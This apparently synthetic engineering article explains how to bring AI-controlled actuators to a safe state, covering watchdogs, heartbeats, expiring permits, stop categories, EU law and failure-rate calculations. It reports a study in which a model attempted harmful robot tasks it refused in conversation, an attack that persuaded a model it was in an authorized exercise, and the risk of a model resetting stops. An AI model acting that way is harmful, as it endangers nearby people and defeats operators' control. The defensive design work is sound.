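# Safe-state design for actuators controlled by AI: timeouts, expiring commands and renewable permits

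## What a safe state is, and where the AI sits in the chain of command

A safe state is the condition designers choose for a machine or program to enter when something goes wrong, because it carries the least risk in that setting. A table saw's safe state is a stopped blade, a train's is brakes on, and a payment system's is money left where it was. The idea is much older than computers. Air pressure holds a train's brakes off, so if a pipe splits or a carriage uncouples, the air escapes and the brakes come on. Many train drivers must also keep pressing a handle or pedal, called a dead man's switch, and the train brakes if they let go.

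AI models now give the commands in some systems of this kind. A language model can pick each motion of a robot arm, or choose a purchase and start the payment. The model can crash, lose its network connection, or run without fault while doing something its operators no longer want. Safe-state design has to bring the equipment to rest in all of these cases without relying on the model.

An actuator turns a command into an effect. NIST, the US standards institute, describes it as the means by which a control system, which it says can be a simple circuit, a program, a person or some other agent, acts on its environment. The definition is meant for devices such as motors and valves, but a software tool that sends money or edits a database also turns commands into effects. The controller issues the commands. In an industrial plant, according to NIST's *Control Loop* entry, the controller reads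 sensors, calculates a new signal from a target value and sends it to the actuators. The sensors then register the resulting change in the process, and the loop repeats. When an AI model is the controller, ordinary software almost always sits between it and the actuator.

### Safe, secure and operational

*A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) defines a safe state as one in which a system does not pose an unreasonable risk. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for electronic safety, has a narrower definition, reproduced in CCAM Taxonomy's *Safe state* (2025), which covers only the operating mode of an item after a failure. This narrower definition fits AI badly, because a model that runs exactly as built and still does something unwanted has not failed in the standard's sense, yet its operators still need a safe state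 to put the equipment in.

The safe state is a property of the equipment, not the computer, a point Stolte and colleagues take from the real-time systems researcher Kopetz. A program can shut down cleanly and still let the crane it controls drop its load. The European Union's new machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), forbids lifting equipment designs in which a load can fall freely when the power fails or the operator stops working the machine.

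Protecting people and protecting property can require opposite designs, and an electric door lock is the usual example. iDigHardware's *FAQs about fail safe and fail secure* (2022), a guide to building codes for doors, describes two kinds. A fail-safe lock needs power to stay locked, so a power cut unlocks it and people can get through the door in a fire. A fail-secure lock needs power to unlock, so a power cut leaves it locked and protects whatever is inside. The definitions in NIST's *fail safe* and NIST's *fail secure* make a similar distinction. A fail-safe shutdown prevents damage to life and property but may allow a security breach, while a fail-secure shutdown keeps the system secure but may allow damage. NIST traces both wordings to Shirey's *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (2007).

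Most real doors avoid this dilemma because the inside handle works whatever the lock is doing. The lock only controls who comes in, and iDigHardware reports that fail-secure hardware is much more common on these doors. Building codes typically require fail-safe hardware where the lock can also keep people from leaving, as an electromagnetic lock can. A designer who can separate controlling entry from allowing exit does not have to trade one against the other. AI systems can use the same kind of separation. A warehouse robot that loses its connection can lose its authority to start new jobs (fail-secure) while its arm keeps hold of the box it has already lifted (fail-safe).

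Some equipment has no safe way to stop at short notice. A car at speed needs its steering, and a two-legged robot that loses power falls over. Such equipment has to be fail-operational, meaning that it keeps working after a fault. Stolte and colleagues make the distinction exact by giving a system a score, o(f), for each combination of faults f:

- o(f) = 1 if the system is in a safe state and still does its job
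- o(f) = 0 if it is in a safe state but has stopped doing its job
- o(f) = −1 in every other case

A score of 0 means fail-safe and a score of −1 means fail-unsafe. With a score of 1, the system is fail-operational if it performs at least as well as the specification requires, and fail-degraded if it performs less well but still safely. Their example is a car whose electronic steering has two motors. When motor A develops a fault, a mechanism forces its torque to zero, which makes motor A fail-safe, but the steering as a whole must keep working. The steering is fail-operational if motor B alone can supply the full torque, and fail-degraded if motor B supplies less but still enough to steer safely.

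Each label also holds only for the faults that the designer considered. A single combination of faults outside that set makes the label false for the whole system. For example, a lock that opens in every power cut can still trap people if its bolt jams.

### From the model to the motor

Grover (2026), in *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, describes a short chain of command on a real robot. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controlled the motors of an SO-101, a low-cost robot arm, through a harness. The harness was a program that called the model in a loop and passed on its answers. On each call, the model received two camera images, the joint positions and the user's instruction. It returned a single action: move the joints, declare the task done, or give up. Checks in the harness, named "safety approvers" by its makers, then trimmed any motion that was too fast or out of bounds.

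A payment agent has the same chain of command but no physical actuator. In Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent*, an application or AI agent collects the buyer's payment details and creates a shared payment token, a limited reference to the card that doesn't reveal its number. The token specifies a seller, a maximum amount and an expiry time, and the seller uses it to take the payment through Stripe. The sample token in Stripe's *The Shared Payment Issued Token object* expires 24 hours after its creation. The agent can also revoke a token early, after which nobody can use it to create a payment.

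A stop can take hold at any of four links in these chains:

| Link | Robot arm | Payment agent | What a stop looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | Chooses the next motion | Chooses the purchase | The model declines or ends the task |
| Software around the model | Harness loop | The agent's application | The program stops calling the model or discards its output |
| Gate | Checks on speed and position | Stripe's check on the token | The gate rejects or trims the command |
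| Actuator | Joint motors | The charge to the card | The motors brake or lose power; a completed charge needs a refund |

The model is the weakest safeguard to rely on. Grover gave the arm three harmful household instructions, such as putting a knife in a toy basket, and ran each five times. GPT-6 Astra never refused. It attempted the harm in all 15 trials and completed it in four; the other attempts failed because the arm handled objects badly. The approvers did not prevent this, since a knife can travel to a toy basket slowly and within bounds. Grover then showed the same model the camera frames from the start of each trial and asked, as a separate question, whether it would carry out the instruction. The model declined in all 15 harmful cases and none of the 15 harmless ones. Fifteen trials with one model and one arm are too few to establish a refusal rate (Grover's interval for refusals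 during action runs from 0 to 20 percent), and the separate question was never tested inside a live loop. The gap is still wide enough to show that refusal in conversation is a poor guide to whether a model will stop a robot.

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes two gates outside the model. A decision gate screens plans and sends bad ones back, and an action gate keeps motor commands within physical limits. Grover's harness had an action gate but no decision gate. The paper argues that safety training, however well it works, does not create a boundary that commands cannot bypass. Burak Oktenli makes a similar argument about military systems in an essay for the Modern War Institute. He cites a 2025 cyberattack in which the attackers convinced a model that it was running an authorized exercise,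 and concludes that permission should be checked where persuasion cannot affect the result. He also wants high-stakes actions to abort if authorization does not arrive in time.

A gate can also act faster than a model. Seeed Studio's *Embodied Agent Architecture Design for reBot B601 RS Robotic Arm* describes a design that checks every point along a movement, 50 times a second, and aborts mid-motion on any violation. The model may have issued only one instruction for the whole movement.

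All of this depends on complete mediation, which means that every effect has to pass through the gate. An agent that holds a payment token but also knows the card number can bypass the token. Stripe's scheme prevents the seller from doing this, because the seller never sees the number. It does less to restrain the agent, which itself sets the maximum amount to match the purchase total. An operator who worries about what the AI will buy needs another check before the agent creates the token.

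### Four things that can run out

An actuator under remote control depends on four things, each of which can be lost separately: power, a heartbeat, a current command and the authority to issue commands. The heartbeat is a message that the controller sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running. If the next one is late, a timer called a watchdog forces a stop. A command can carry an expiry time, after which the actuator ignores it. Authority can also be temporary, granted by a permit, or lease, that lapses at a set time unless its issuer renews it.

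Expiring commands, watchdog timeouts and renewable permits respond differently to a lost connection. Suppose a warehouse arm receives a new command and a heartbeat every 0.1 seconds over a wireless link. Each command expires 0.2 seconds after the controller issues it, and the watchdog times out after 0.5 seconds without a heartbeat. The operator renewed the arm's 60-second permit 20 seconds ago. The link fails just after a command and a heartbeat arrive.

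- **0.2 seconds:** The last command expires. The arm has nothing left to carry out, so it slows down and holds its position.
- **0.5 seconds:** The watchdog runs out. It applies the brakes and cuts power to the motors.
- **40 seconds:** The permit lapses. If the link comes back after this, the gate rejects new commands until the operator renews the permit.

The watchdog cut power to the motors, although the building's power supply was still working. The settings determine whether the watchdog acts before or after the last command expires. If that command had allowed 30 seconds to carry a box to the far shelf, the watchdog would have acted first.

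Timeouts and expiring commands don't stop a model that keeps running but does the wrong thing, because fresh commands and heartbeats keep arriving on time and neither timer runs out. The permit can still end the model's control, provided that someone other than the controller decides whether to renew it.

### Stopping on silence

In each step of that timeline, the arm stops because something fails to arrive. Most machines also accept a stop message, but it has to cross a link that may already have failed. Sending several copies helps against random losses. If each copy has a one-in-ten chance of being lost, independently of the others, three copies will all be lost one time in a thousand. Repetition doesn't help if the cable is cut or the sender crashes, because then no copy arrives.

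An actuator that stops when messages cease doesn't need to receive a stop command. A timer beside the actuator counts down whatever happens to the controller or the link, so a failed link, a failed controller and a deliberate decision to stop sending all have the same result. The timer also limits the residual window, which is the longest time the actuator can still act after someone has decided to stop it. Apart from small transmission delays, that window is the length of the timer plus the time the machine takes to come to rest.

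The European Union's *Directive 2006/42/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006) already requires a machine under cable-less control to stop automatically when it does not receive correct signals, including when communication is lost. The 2023 regulation that replaces the directive puts failure of the network connection under the same heading as failure of the power supply. However, loss of communication determines only when to act, and the designer still has to choose a response that is safe. The security control in Open Security Architecture's *SI-17 Fail-safe Procedures* also treats lost communication as a failure, but the responses it lists range from shutting processes down to doing nothing.

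The scheme can fail in two ways. First, a system can detect that the signal has stopped and carry on anyway. *Harness Engineering for Physical AI* (Lee, Chae and Park, 2026) found that ROS 2, a common software layer for robots, may report a missed deadline or a lost sign of life without triggering any fallback. Developers have to write the fallback themselves for each robot. Second, a system can receive a false sign of life. In 2003 a train driver near Waterfall, south of Sydney, died of a heart attack at the controls, and the weight of his body kept the dead man's pedal down. A program that keeps sending heartbeats after the model behind it has frozen would defeat a watchdog in the same way.

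If a machine stops when commands cease, any communication fault that outlasts the timeout will stop it. The warehouse arm halts whenever its radio drops out for more than half a second, even if nobody is near it and its last command was harmless. Engineers call this a nuisance trip. A five-second timeout would avoid more of these stops, but a cart moving at one meter per second on an old instruction would then travel five meters before the timer ran out, instead of half a meter. After a stop, someone may have to restart the machine deliberately, because the 2006 directive allows a machine in automatic mode to restart without intervention only if that creates no hazard.

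People who find a safety stop inconvenient also tend to disable it. A powerboat's kill cord cuts the engine if the driver wearing it goes overboard, but some drivers tie it to the boat instead, and people have died as a result.

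## How machines stop when power or signal is lost

A timer can stop a machine when its signal is lost. An older method, which engineers call de-energize-to-stop design, needs no timer. The machine uses energy to stay in its running state, and a spring or weight returns it to rest when that energy is lost. A train's air brakes work this way, as do most of the parts that stop a factory robot.

### What the energy holds back

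In a spring-applied brake, springs push a plate against a friction disc on the motor shaft. Current through an electromagnet pulls the plate clear and lets the shaft turn. If the current stops, the springs clamp the disc, whether the cause is a stop button, a blown fuse or a severed cable. The brake needs no power to engage because the springs store the braking force.

A spring-return valve does the same job for liquids and gases. Air pressure or an electric coil holds the valve in its working position, and a spring pushes it back when the pressure or current disappears. The designer has to decide which way the spring pushes. The fuel valve on a burner should spring closed, while a valve that supplies cooling water may need to spring open.

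A contactor is a heavy switch between the electricity supply and a motor. A small current through its coil holds the main contacts closed against a spring, which opens them if the current stops. In a simple machine, that current passes through the stop button, and pressing the button breaks the circuit. A cut wire also breaks the circuit, so it stops the machine instead of disabling the button. Light curtains, which guard an opening with a row of light beams, work in a similar way. The curtain sends 24 volts while the opening is clear, and the machine stops if the voltage falls to zero, whether an arm blocks a beam or a cable tears.

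Many modern motors run from an electronic drive, which rapidly switches current on and off to make the alternating voltage that turns the motor. These drives often have Safe Torque Off, a function defined in the standard IEC 61800-5-2. It removes the control voltage from the power semiconductors in the drive's output stage, according to *Safe torque off function*, a product manual page archived on ManualsLib. The drive can then no longer produce torque, and a running motor coasts to a stop. The function has two channels, and its safety ratings hold only if the installer uses both.

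Safe Torque Off stops the drive from producing torque in the motor but leaves the drive connected to the mains. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* describes this as an advantage, since the machine needs no external contactors and responds faster. However, parts of the drive stay live, so an electrician still needs an isolating switch. Schneider Electric adds that the function is meant to help prevent an unintended start, not to stop a moving motor. A heavy saw blade can spin for a long time after the torque is removed.

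### Stop categories

The standard IEC 60204-1, on the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops by what happens to the power:

- **Category 0** cuts power to the actuators at once. The machine coasts, or mechanical brakes halt it. An emergency stop that opens the contactors of a conveyor is a category 0 stop, and so is Safe Torque Off.
- **Category 1** keeps the power on to slow the machine, then cuts it at standstill. In ManualsLib's *Safety application examples*, an emergency-stop button or a broken light-curtain beam starts a stop of this kind, and a safety function monitors whether the drive stops within a preset time.
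- **Category 2** brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on. A robot arm that holds a part still while a worker fastens it is one example.

The choice between categories 0 and 1 often depends on momentum. Suppose a spindle takes 30 seconds to coast to a stop but only two seconds to stop under powered braking. Category 1 is then much safer for a person reaching toward it, provided the drive works for those two seconds. In case the drive fails, a timer cuts the power after, say, three seconds, whatever the spindle is doing. The worst case is then three seconds of unwanted motion plus the full coasting time.

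An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, because category 2 leaves the machine able to move. For normal stops, the European Union's 2023 machinery regulation requires the machine to cut the energy supply to its actuators once it has stopped. If production requires the power to stay on, the machine has to monitor the stop and maintain it. This monitoring is very important under AI control, because one new command from the model could make a powered arm move again. A separate safety controller can watch the joint positions during the stop and cut the power if any joint moves.

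### Why a person has to reset the stop

Releasing an emergency-stop button must not restart the machine. Under the machinery regulation, the stop command stays in force until someone deliberately disengages the button, and disengaging it only permits a restart. The person who pressed the button may be inside the machine or have a hand caught in it, and whoever releases the button may not be able to see them. The button therefore latches, or stays down once pressed. To restart the machine, the operator releases the button, resets the safety circuit and then gives a separate start command.

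Neuron Automation's *SF_EmergencyStop block* describes the same logic in software. The block restores its release signal only when the button's input has returned to normal and a reset has occurred. With automatic reset turned off, the reset signal has to change from off to on, so the block ignores the constant signal from a reset button that somebody has taped down. The manual permits automatic reset only where starting the safety controller cannot create a hazard.

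Latching is especially useful when the controller is an AI model, because the model may keep sending commands during the stop. Suppose an arm halts at 10 degrees and the model commands it to move to 80. Without a latch, the arm would swing toward 80 degrees as soon as someone released the stop button. The model must also be unable to reset the latch. If the reset is an ordinary software message on a network the model can use, the model could send it while trying to finish its task.

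A drive with Safe Torque Off may not provide the latch. SEW-Eurodrive's *Safe Torque Off function* warns that, depending on the settings, the drive may restart by itself as soon as its safety inputs receive a valid signal again. A loose wire that briefly loses contact could then stop an arm and restart it with nobody near the controls. ManualsLib's *Fundamental safety technology principles* assigns the prevention of automatic restarts to the external safety controller, which the machine builder has to supply.

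### A worked reliability calculation

Engineers can estimate how often such a chain will fail to stop the machine. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a Siemens reference calculation for an emergency stop. Each part of the chain has a PFHD, the probability per hour of a dangerous failure, meaning one that leaves the chain unable to stop the machine. The PFHD excludes failures that stop the machine needlessly.

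| Part of the chain | What it consists of | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The emergency-stop button and its monitored contacts | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Evaluation | A safety-rated industrial computer with its input and output modules | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Reaction | Two contactors that cut the power | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Whole chain | | about 7.36 × 10⁻⁹ |

The stop fails if any one of the three parts fails. Because the probabilities are so small, adding them gives the probability of failure for the whole chain. (Ding and colleagues give 7.35 × 10⁻⁹, which differs only by rounding.) The sum is equivalent to one dangerous failure in about 136 million hours, or roughly 15,500 years of continuous operation. A company running 10,000 such machines around the clock should expect one dangerous failure about every 19 months.

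The standard ISO 13849-1 converts this number into a performance level, or PL, from a (lowest) to e (highest). PL d covers rates from 10⁻⁷ up to 10⁻⁶ per hour, and PL e covers rates below 10⁻⁷. The Siemens chain is more than ten times below that limit, so it reaches PL e. Four properties of the design go into the calculation:

- **Category** describes the structure of the circuit, from B and 1 up to 4, and has nothing to do with the stop categories above. In category 4, which the button and contactors meet, no single fault disables the stop, and a build-up of undetected faults does not disable it either.
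- **MTTFD** is the mean time to a dangerous failure of one channel, such as one of the two contactors.
- **Diagnostic coverage (DC)** is the share of dangerous failures that the system's own checks detect. It is at least 99 percent for the button and contactors.
- **Common-cause failure (CCF)** is a failure of both channels for the same reason, such as overheating. The standard scores the precautions against it, for example separate wiring, and the design needs at least 65 points.

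For parts that wear out through switching, the MTTFD calculation starts from B10, the number of cycles after which a tenth of the parts have failed. For example, an imaginary contactor might have a B10 of one million cycles, with half of its failures being dangerous. A tenth of such contactors will have failed dangerously after two million cycles, and the standard's method is to multiply this by ten to estimate the mean, giving 20 million cycles. At ten cycles an hour, day and night, the contactor makes 87,600 cycles a year. Its MTTFD is therefore about 228 years, or 5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. A single such contactor could not reach PL e, which is one reason the reference design has two monitored contactors.

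About 68 percent of the total risk comes from the evaluation electronics and only about 20 percent from the contactors. These shares depend on the method, so the figures are a good guide to the order of magnitude but not to which part to improve. In the cross-check that Ding and colleagues report under a second standard, IEC 62061, the same contactors come out at 7.30 × 10⁻⁹, five times worse, and become the largest item. The total rises to 1.24 × 10⁻⁸, which still meets that standard's level 3, the equivalent of PL e.

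The sum has no term for an AI model, so the result holds however badly the model behaves, as long as the model cannot change the safety computer's program or settings. The sum also leaves out the chance that nobody presses the button in time, or that an engineer wired the circuit wrongly. Ding and colleagues stress that the values apply only to these components and that any other installation needs its own calculation. Their walking robot has no equivalent of the contactor row, because it would fall if contactors cut its power.

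### Faults that defeat power removal

Current can melt a contactor's contacts together, and the spring may then be too weak to pull them apart when the coil loses power. The standard remedy is to put two contactors in series, so that either one can break the circuit. Each contactor has a small auxiliary contact, linked mechanically to the main ones, that shows whether it has opened. If either has not, the safety controller will not start the machine. A demonstration project on DigiKey's forum includes this check for welded contacts.

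Most of the protection from using two contactors comes from checking them for welds. Suppose each contactor welds once in 100 years on average and the two fail independently. Without monitoring, the first weld goes unnoticed because the other contactor still stops the machine. After ten years, each has about a 10 percent chance of having welded, so the chance that both have is about 1 in 100. If the controller checks both every day, the machine loses both only if the second welds within a day of the first, and the chance of that over ten years is at most about 1 in 180,000. Neither figure includes the chance of a power surge welding both at once, which is why the standards score precautions against common causes.

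A short circuit can defeat the signal wires in a similar way. If a light curtain's output touches another 24-volt wire, the safety controller keeps receiving the "clear" signal even when somebody walks through the beams. Light curtains guard against this with test pulses. The curtain drops each of its two outputs to zero, too briefly to stop the machine, and checks that the voltage falls. It pulses the outputs at different moments, so a pulse that appears on both shows that their wires are touching. If either output stays at zero for longer than a test pulse, the machine stops.

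Test pulses cannot detect a stuck valve. Dirt or corrosion can jam a valve so firmly that its spring cannot move it, even though the coil and wiring pass every electrical test. A position sensor on the valve reveals the fault the next time the valve should move, and a second valve in series can still shut off the flow. If a valve rarely moves, operators sometimes close it partway on a schedule to check that it isn't stuck.

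Safe Torque Off has no contacts that can weld shut, but its semiconductors can fail as short circuits. One such failure cannot keep a motor turning, but two in certain combinations can jerk a permanent-magnet motor through part of a turn before it locks. In a motor with four pairs of magnetic poles, the jerk can be up to 45 degrees. A gearbox reduces the movement at the arm, but designers still have to allow for it where fingers may be close.

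A suspended load can fall during a stop even when every part works. Schneider Electric warns that Safe Torque Off disables the motor immediately, while the holding brake takes time to engage. In free fall, the load drops ½gt², where g is 9.8 meters per second squared and t is the brake's delay. A delay of 0.1 seconds allows a fall of 5 centimeters, and 0.3 seconds allows 44 centimeters, by which time the load is moving at almost 3 meters per second. Friction and gearing make the real drop smaller. A category 1 stop avoids most of the drop by holding the load with the motor until the brake has closed. That does not help if the drive fails, and Schneider Electric says that a machine whose safety depends on holding a load up needs a suitable external brake.

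Energy can also remain after the supply is lost, in compressed air, a spinning flywheel or the capacitors of a drive. An air cylinder can still push with full force if a valve traps air inside it. The machinery regulation requires designers to provide a safe way to release such energy. It makes an exception for circuits that must stay connected, for example to hold a part in place, but requires special steps to protect operators from them.

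### What the rules require

The 2023 machinery regulation replaces the 2006 directive on January 20, 2027. TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains that the two laws do not overlap, so machinery placed on the market up to January 19 falls under the old rules. Under the new regulation, losing or regaining power or a network connection must not create a hazard. Nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once it has received a stop command, and stop controls take priority over start controls. Most machines need an emergency stop, but only as a backup to other safeguards, so a manufacturer cannot use one to justify letting an AI model make dangerous movements.

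The 2006 directive required wirelessly controlled machines to stop automatically when communication failed. The new regulation's general rule is only that a communication failure must not lead to a hazardous situation. This gives designers more freedom with machines that are dangerous to stop suddenly, but they must show that whatever the machine does instead is safe. For machinery with self-evolving behavior, the regulation also requires that the control system keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and that people be able to correct it at all times.

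In the EU's AI Act, *Article 14* (European Commission) requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". This duty applies "as appropriate and proportionate", and the article does not define a safe state. Because the safe state applies to the AI system rather than the equipment, a button that halts the software but leaves a load in midair might appear to meet the wording. The article does not require an automatic stop when a signal fails.

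Article 14 does not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for listed uses, which include safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity. For AI in regulated products, the date is August 2, 2028. The same law exempted machinery from following these rules directly. Instead, the European Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery regulation, and they must apply by August 2, 2028.

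Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, call the intervening period a two-year limbo. They describe a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognize a person and never brakes, leaving no record of why. EUROGIP, a French workplace safety body, points out that the machinery regulation's existing safety requirements still apply in full. These requirements cover part of the forklift case. Machines with self-evolving behavior must record data on their safety decisions and keep it for a year, but only so that manufacturers can demonstrate compliance when a national authority asks, and the driver has no right to see it. De-energize-to-stop design would not have helped the driver either, because the power and signals were present and the AI failed to recognize the person.

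ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025. According to Ding and colleagues, it and a companion document define ways for robots to work near people, including a safety-rated monitored stop, in which the robot stands still under supervision while a person is close. They add that these methods assume the robot becomes safe when it stops or loses power. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several countries published nonbinding guidance on AI in operational technology, the computer systems that run physical equipment. The guidance calls for human oversight and fail-safe mechanisms around the AI.

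## Watchdog timers and heartbeats

A computer can freeze with its outputs switched on. If it was running a motor, current keeps flowing, and a brake that engages only when the current fails stays released. A watchdog timer guards against this with a countdown that the program must restart before it reaches zero, which engineers call kicking the watchdog. If no kick arrives in time, the watchdog cuts power to the outputs, restarts the computer, or does both.

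### Three kinds of watchdog

Suppose a watchdog has a 100-millisecond timeout, and a robot's control program kicks it at the end of each pass through its main loop, about every 80 milliseconds. If the program gets stuck partway through a pass, it doesn't send the next kick, and the watchdog acts 100 milliseconds after the last kick. The watchdog needs its own clock because a timer that shares the processor's clock stops when that clock fails.

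A simple watchdog like this accepts a kick from any code, including code that has crashed. Ganssle (2011), in *Great Watchdog Timers For Embedded Systems*, describes a gauge that measured the thickness of hot steel with gamma rays. Its code crashed, and the watchdog correctly closed a lead shutter over the radioactive source. But the crashed code was still executing, and it caused the watchdog to reopen the shutter while the company's vice president of engineering had his head in the path of the beam. Some chips make accidental kicks less likely by requiring the program to write two particular numbers in turn. Others let the program change the watchdog's settings, so a runaway program can switch it off.

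A windowed watchdog also trips if a kick comes too early. With a window from 75 to 100 milliseconds, the robot's usual kick at 80 milliseconds is fine, but a kick at 10 milliseconds stops the machine. Ganssle reasons that a crashed program usually speeds up or slows down, so it will rarely kick within the window by chance. The designer has to know the program's timing well, because a harmless early kick also stops the machine.

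A question-and-answer watchdog, usually a separate chip, sends the processor a number and checks that the correct answer comes back within a time limit. The designer can choose a calculation that exercises the processor's arithmetic and memory, so a processor that responds on time but calculates incorrectly will fail the test. The number changes each time, so a stuck program can't pass by repeating its last answer. Car engine controllers often use this type of watchdog.

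| Fault | Simple | Windowed | Question-and-answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor halts, or loops without kicking | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it |
| Runaway loop kicks far too often | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it |
| Arithmetic is wrong but timing is normal | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it if the question uses the faulty part |
| One task dies while the task that kicks survives | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it, unless the answer depends on the dead task |
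| Program runs correctly on wrong data | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

To detect dead tasks, Ganssle proposes that each task add one to its own counter whenever it runs. A separate watchdog task regularly compares each counter with that task's minimum and maximum, for example once a second. It kicks the hardware timer only if all the counts are in range, and then sets them back to zero. With a one-second check, a task that should run every 50 milliseconds should have a count of about 20. For less regular tasks, the developer finds the limits by recording counts during a long test run.

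The software around an AI model also needs a watchdog. A language model may take several seconds to answer, and the time varies, so its time limit has to be loose. A designer can set a short watchdog timeout for the motor-control software and a longer one for the model.

After a trip, Ganssle recommends restarting the processor and every device connected to it, since nobody knows what state the crash left them in. The watchdog also has to put dangerous hardware into its safe state directly, because the computer may never recover. Automatic restarts can hide a fault. One company with several thousand units in the field found its product responding more and more slowly because the watchdog was restarting the processor up to several thousand times a second. Customers noticed only the delay. A robot should record every trip and, after a few in a row, stay stopped until somebody has read the record.

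### Heartbeats across a network

When the controller and the actuator communicate over a network, the watchdog sits beside the actuator and the kicks arrive as messages. PROFIsafe, a common safety protocol for factory networks, works this way. PROFIBUS & PROFINET International's *PROFIsafe System Description* (2016) explains that the protocol treats the network as a "black channel", which means it does not rely on the network's speed or error checks. The safety controller and the safety device at either end do all the checking.

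The controller sends each device a message in every cycle, and both ends number the messages consecutively. The device uses this number when it replies, so the controller can confirm that the message arrived in the right order. According to PROFIBUS & PROFINET International's *PROFIsafe the solution*, a single alternating bit would have been enough, but network switches can store messages and deliver them late. The designers therefore chose a 24-bit counter, which repeats only after more than 16 million messages. An old "keep moving" message that a switch delivers late will have the wrong number.

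Each message also has a checksum, a number calculated from its contents. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the results differ. The manual page *PROFIsafe description* shows a message layout with a 24-bit checksum, which a randomly scrambled message would match about once in 16.8 million tries. The equipment maker ABB notes that in one version of the protocol a wrong consecutive number causes a checksum error, so a single comparison detects both a wrong number and altered contents. An attacker who knows the method can calculate a valid checksum, so some systems use cryptographic heartbeats.

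The device restarts its watchdog only when a new message arrives. If the watchdog runs out or the checksum is wrong, the device replaces the controller's values with ones the designer has chosen as safe, such as zero speed for a drive. The controller can also order this replacement while the link is working by setting a bit in the message's control byte.

The machine does not resume by itself when messages return. In PLCnext, Phoenix Contact's industrial control platform, the device waits for an operator's acknowledgement after a communication, checksum or watchdog error. ABB's software sets a request signal once the fault has cleared, and the device returns to normal operation after it receives the acknowledgement signal. The AI model must have no way to send that signal, just as it must have no way to reset an emergency stop.

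SEW-Eurodrive's *Entering safety parameters* recommends a watchdog time of at least three cycles of the safety program. It gives 150 milliseconds or more as typical, with cycles no shorter than 50 milliseconds. The heartbeats come from the safety controller, so they show that the controller and the link are working. They don't show whether an AI model planning the robot's movements on another computer is still running. If that model freezes, the safety controller has to detect this separately and order the stop.

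### Command-loss timers on spacecraft

A spacecraft's command-loss timer is a watchdog that restarts whenever a command arrives from Earth. It typically runs for days or weeks, because controllers often have nothing to send and ground antennas also serve other spacecraft. When the timer runs out, the onboard computer responds as if its receiver has failed and tries to restore contact, for example by switching to a backup receiver. Shutting down would be the worst response, since nobody can travel to the spacecraft to turn it on again.

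The response to an expired timer needs as much testing as an emergency stop. NASA's *MPL Uplink Loss Timer Software/Test Errors (1998)* (2001) found that the Mars Polar Lander project had not properly tested the lander's ability to switch to its backup equipment. NASA recommended that tests before launch assume a failure in either set of equipment, in every phase of the mission. The lander was lost in 1999, probably for another reason. The Aerospace Corporation, which investigates failures for US space programs, attributes the loss to a descent engine that shut down too early.

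Machines on the ground can use both kinds of timer. A driverless truck in a remote mine could brake after half a second without a signal, then switch to a second radio after ten minutes.

### Reaction time and stopping distance

The worst moment for a controller to fail is just after it has sent a heartbeat. That heartbeat crosses the network and restarts the actuator's watchdog, which then has to run its full length. After that, the actuator's electronics need time to order the stop, and the machine needs time to come to rest. The worst-case reaction time is therefore

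T = transmission time + watchdog time + processing time + stopping time

For example, a warehouse cart moving at 1.5 meters per second might have a transmission time of 40 milliseconds, a watchdog time of 150, a processing time of 20 and a stopping time of 500, or 0.71 seconds in total. The cart travels at full speed for the first 0.21 seconds and covers 32 centimeters. If it then brakes evenly, it averages half its full speed and covers another 38 centimeters, which brings the total to about 70. With a one-second watchdog, the same cart would travel almost two meters.

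Ding and colleagues measured or looked up each of these terms for their walking robot, which a light curtain guards:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Light curtain detects a person | 11 ms |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4–10 ms |
| Safety controller runs its program | 15–40 ms |
| Message crosses the radio link | 30–39 ms, or up to 192 ms if the watchdog has to act |
| Robot receives the order | 5–20 ms |
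| Robot comes to a balanced standstill | 0.3–1.0 s |

The team's worst-case total is about 1.1 seconds, which matches the sum of the slowest times when the radio link works (1.12 seconds). If the link fails just as a person crosses the light curtain, the watchdog has to trigger the stop, and the total rises to 1.27 seconds. That is close to the slowest stop in the team's connection-loss tests, which took 1.3 seconds.

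ISO 13855 calculates the light curtain's distance from the hazard as S = K × T + C, where T is this time. K is the speed of an approaching person, set at 1.6 meters per second for walking. C allows for how far a hand or arm can reach through the beams before the curtain detects it. For a curtain that detects objects 30 millimeters thick, C is 8 × (30 − 14), or 128 millimeters. The curtain then has to stand 1.92 meters from the hazard if T is 1.12 seconds, and 2.16 meters if T is 1.27 seconds. A robot that can walk toward the curtain needs more room, because its speed adds to the person's.

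Most of this distance comes from the robot's stopping time. Removing the watchdog delay would bring the curtain only about 30 centimeters closer. For the warehouse cart, which brakes in half a second, the watchdog delay makes up a larger share of the total.

### How often a watchdog stops a healthy machine

A shorter watchdog time reduces how far a robot moves after it loses contact with its controller, but causes more nuisance trips. Suppose the robot expects a heartbeat every 50 milliseconds, and its watchdog trips after it misses n heartbeats in a row. If the network loses each heartbeat independently with probability p, the chance of losing n in a row is p to the power n. With p at 1 percent and n at 3, that chance is one in a million.

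At 20 heartbeats a second, the robot should receive about 1.7 million a day, so a one-in-a-million chance of a needless stop at each heartbeat means about 1.7 such stops a day. Raising n to 5 reduces this to about one stop every 16 years, and the cart travels only 15 centimeters farther before it starts to brake. On these numbers, the reduction in needless stops easily justifies a slightly longer watchdog timeout.

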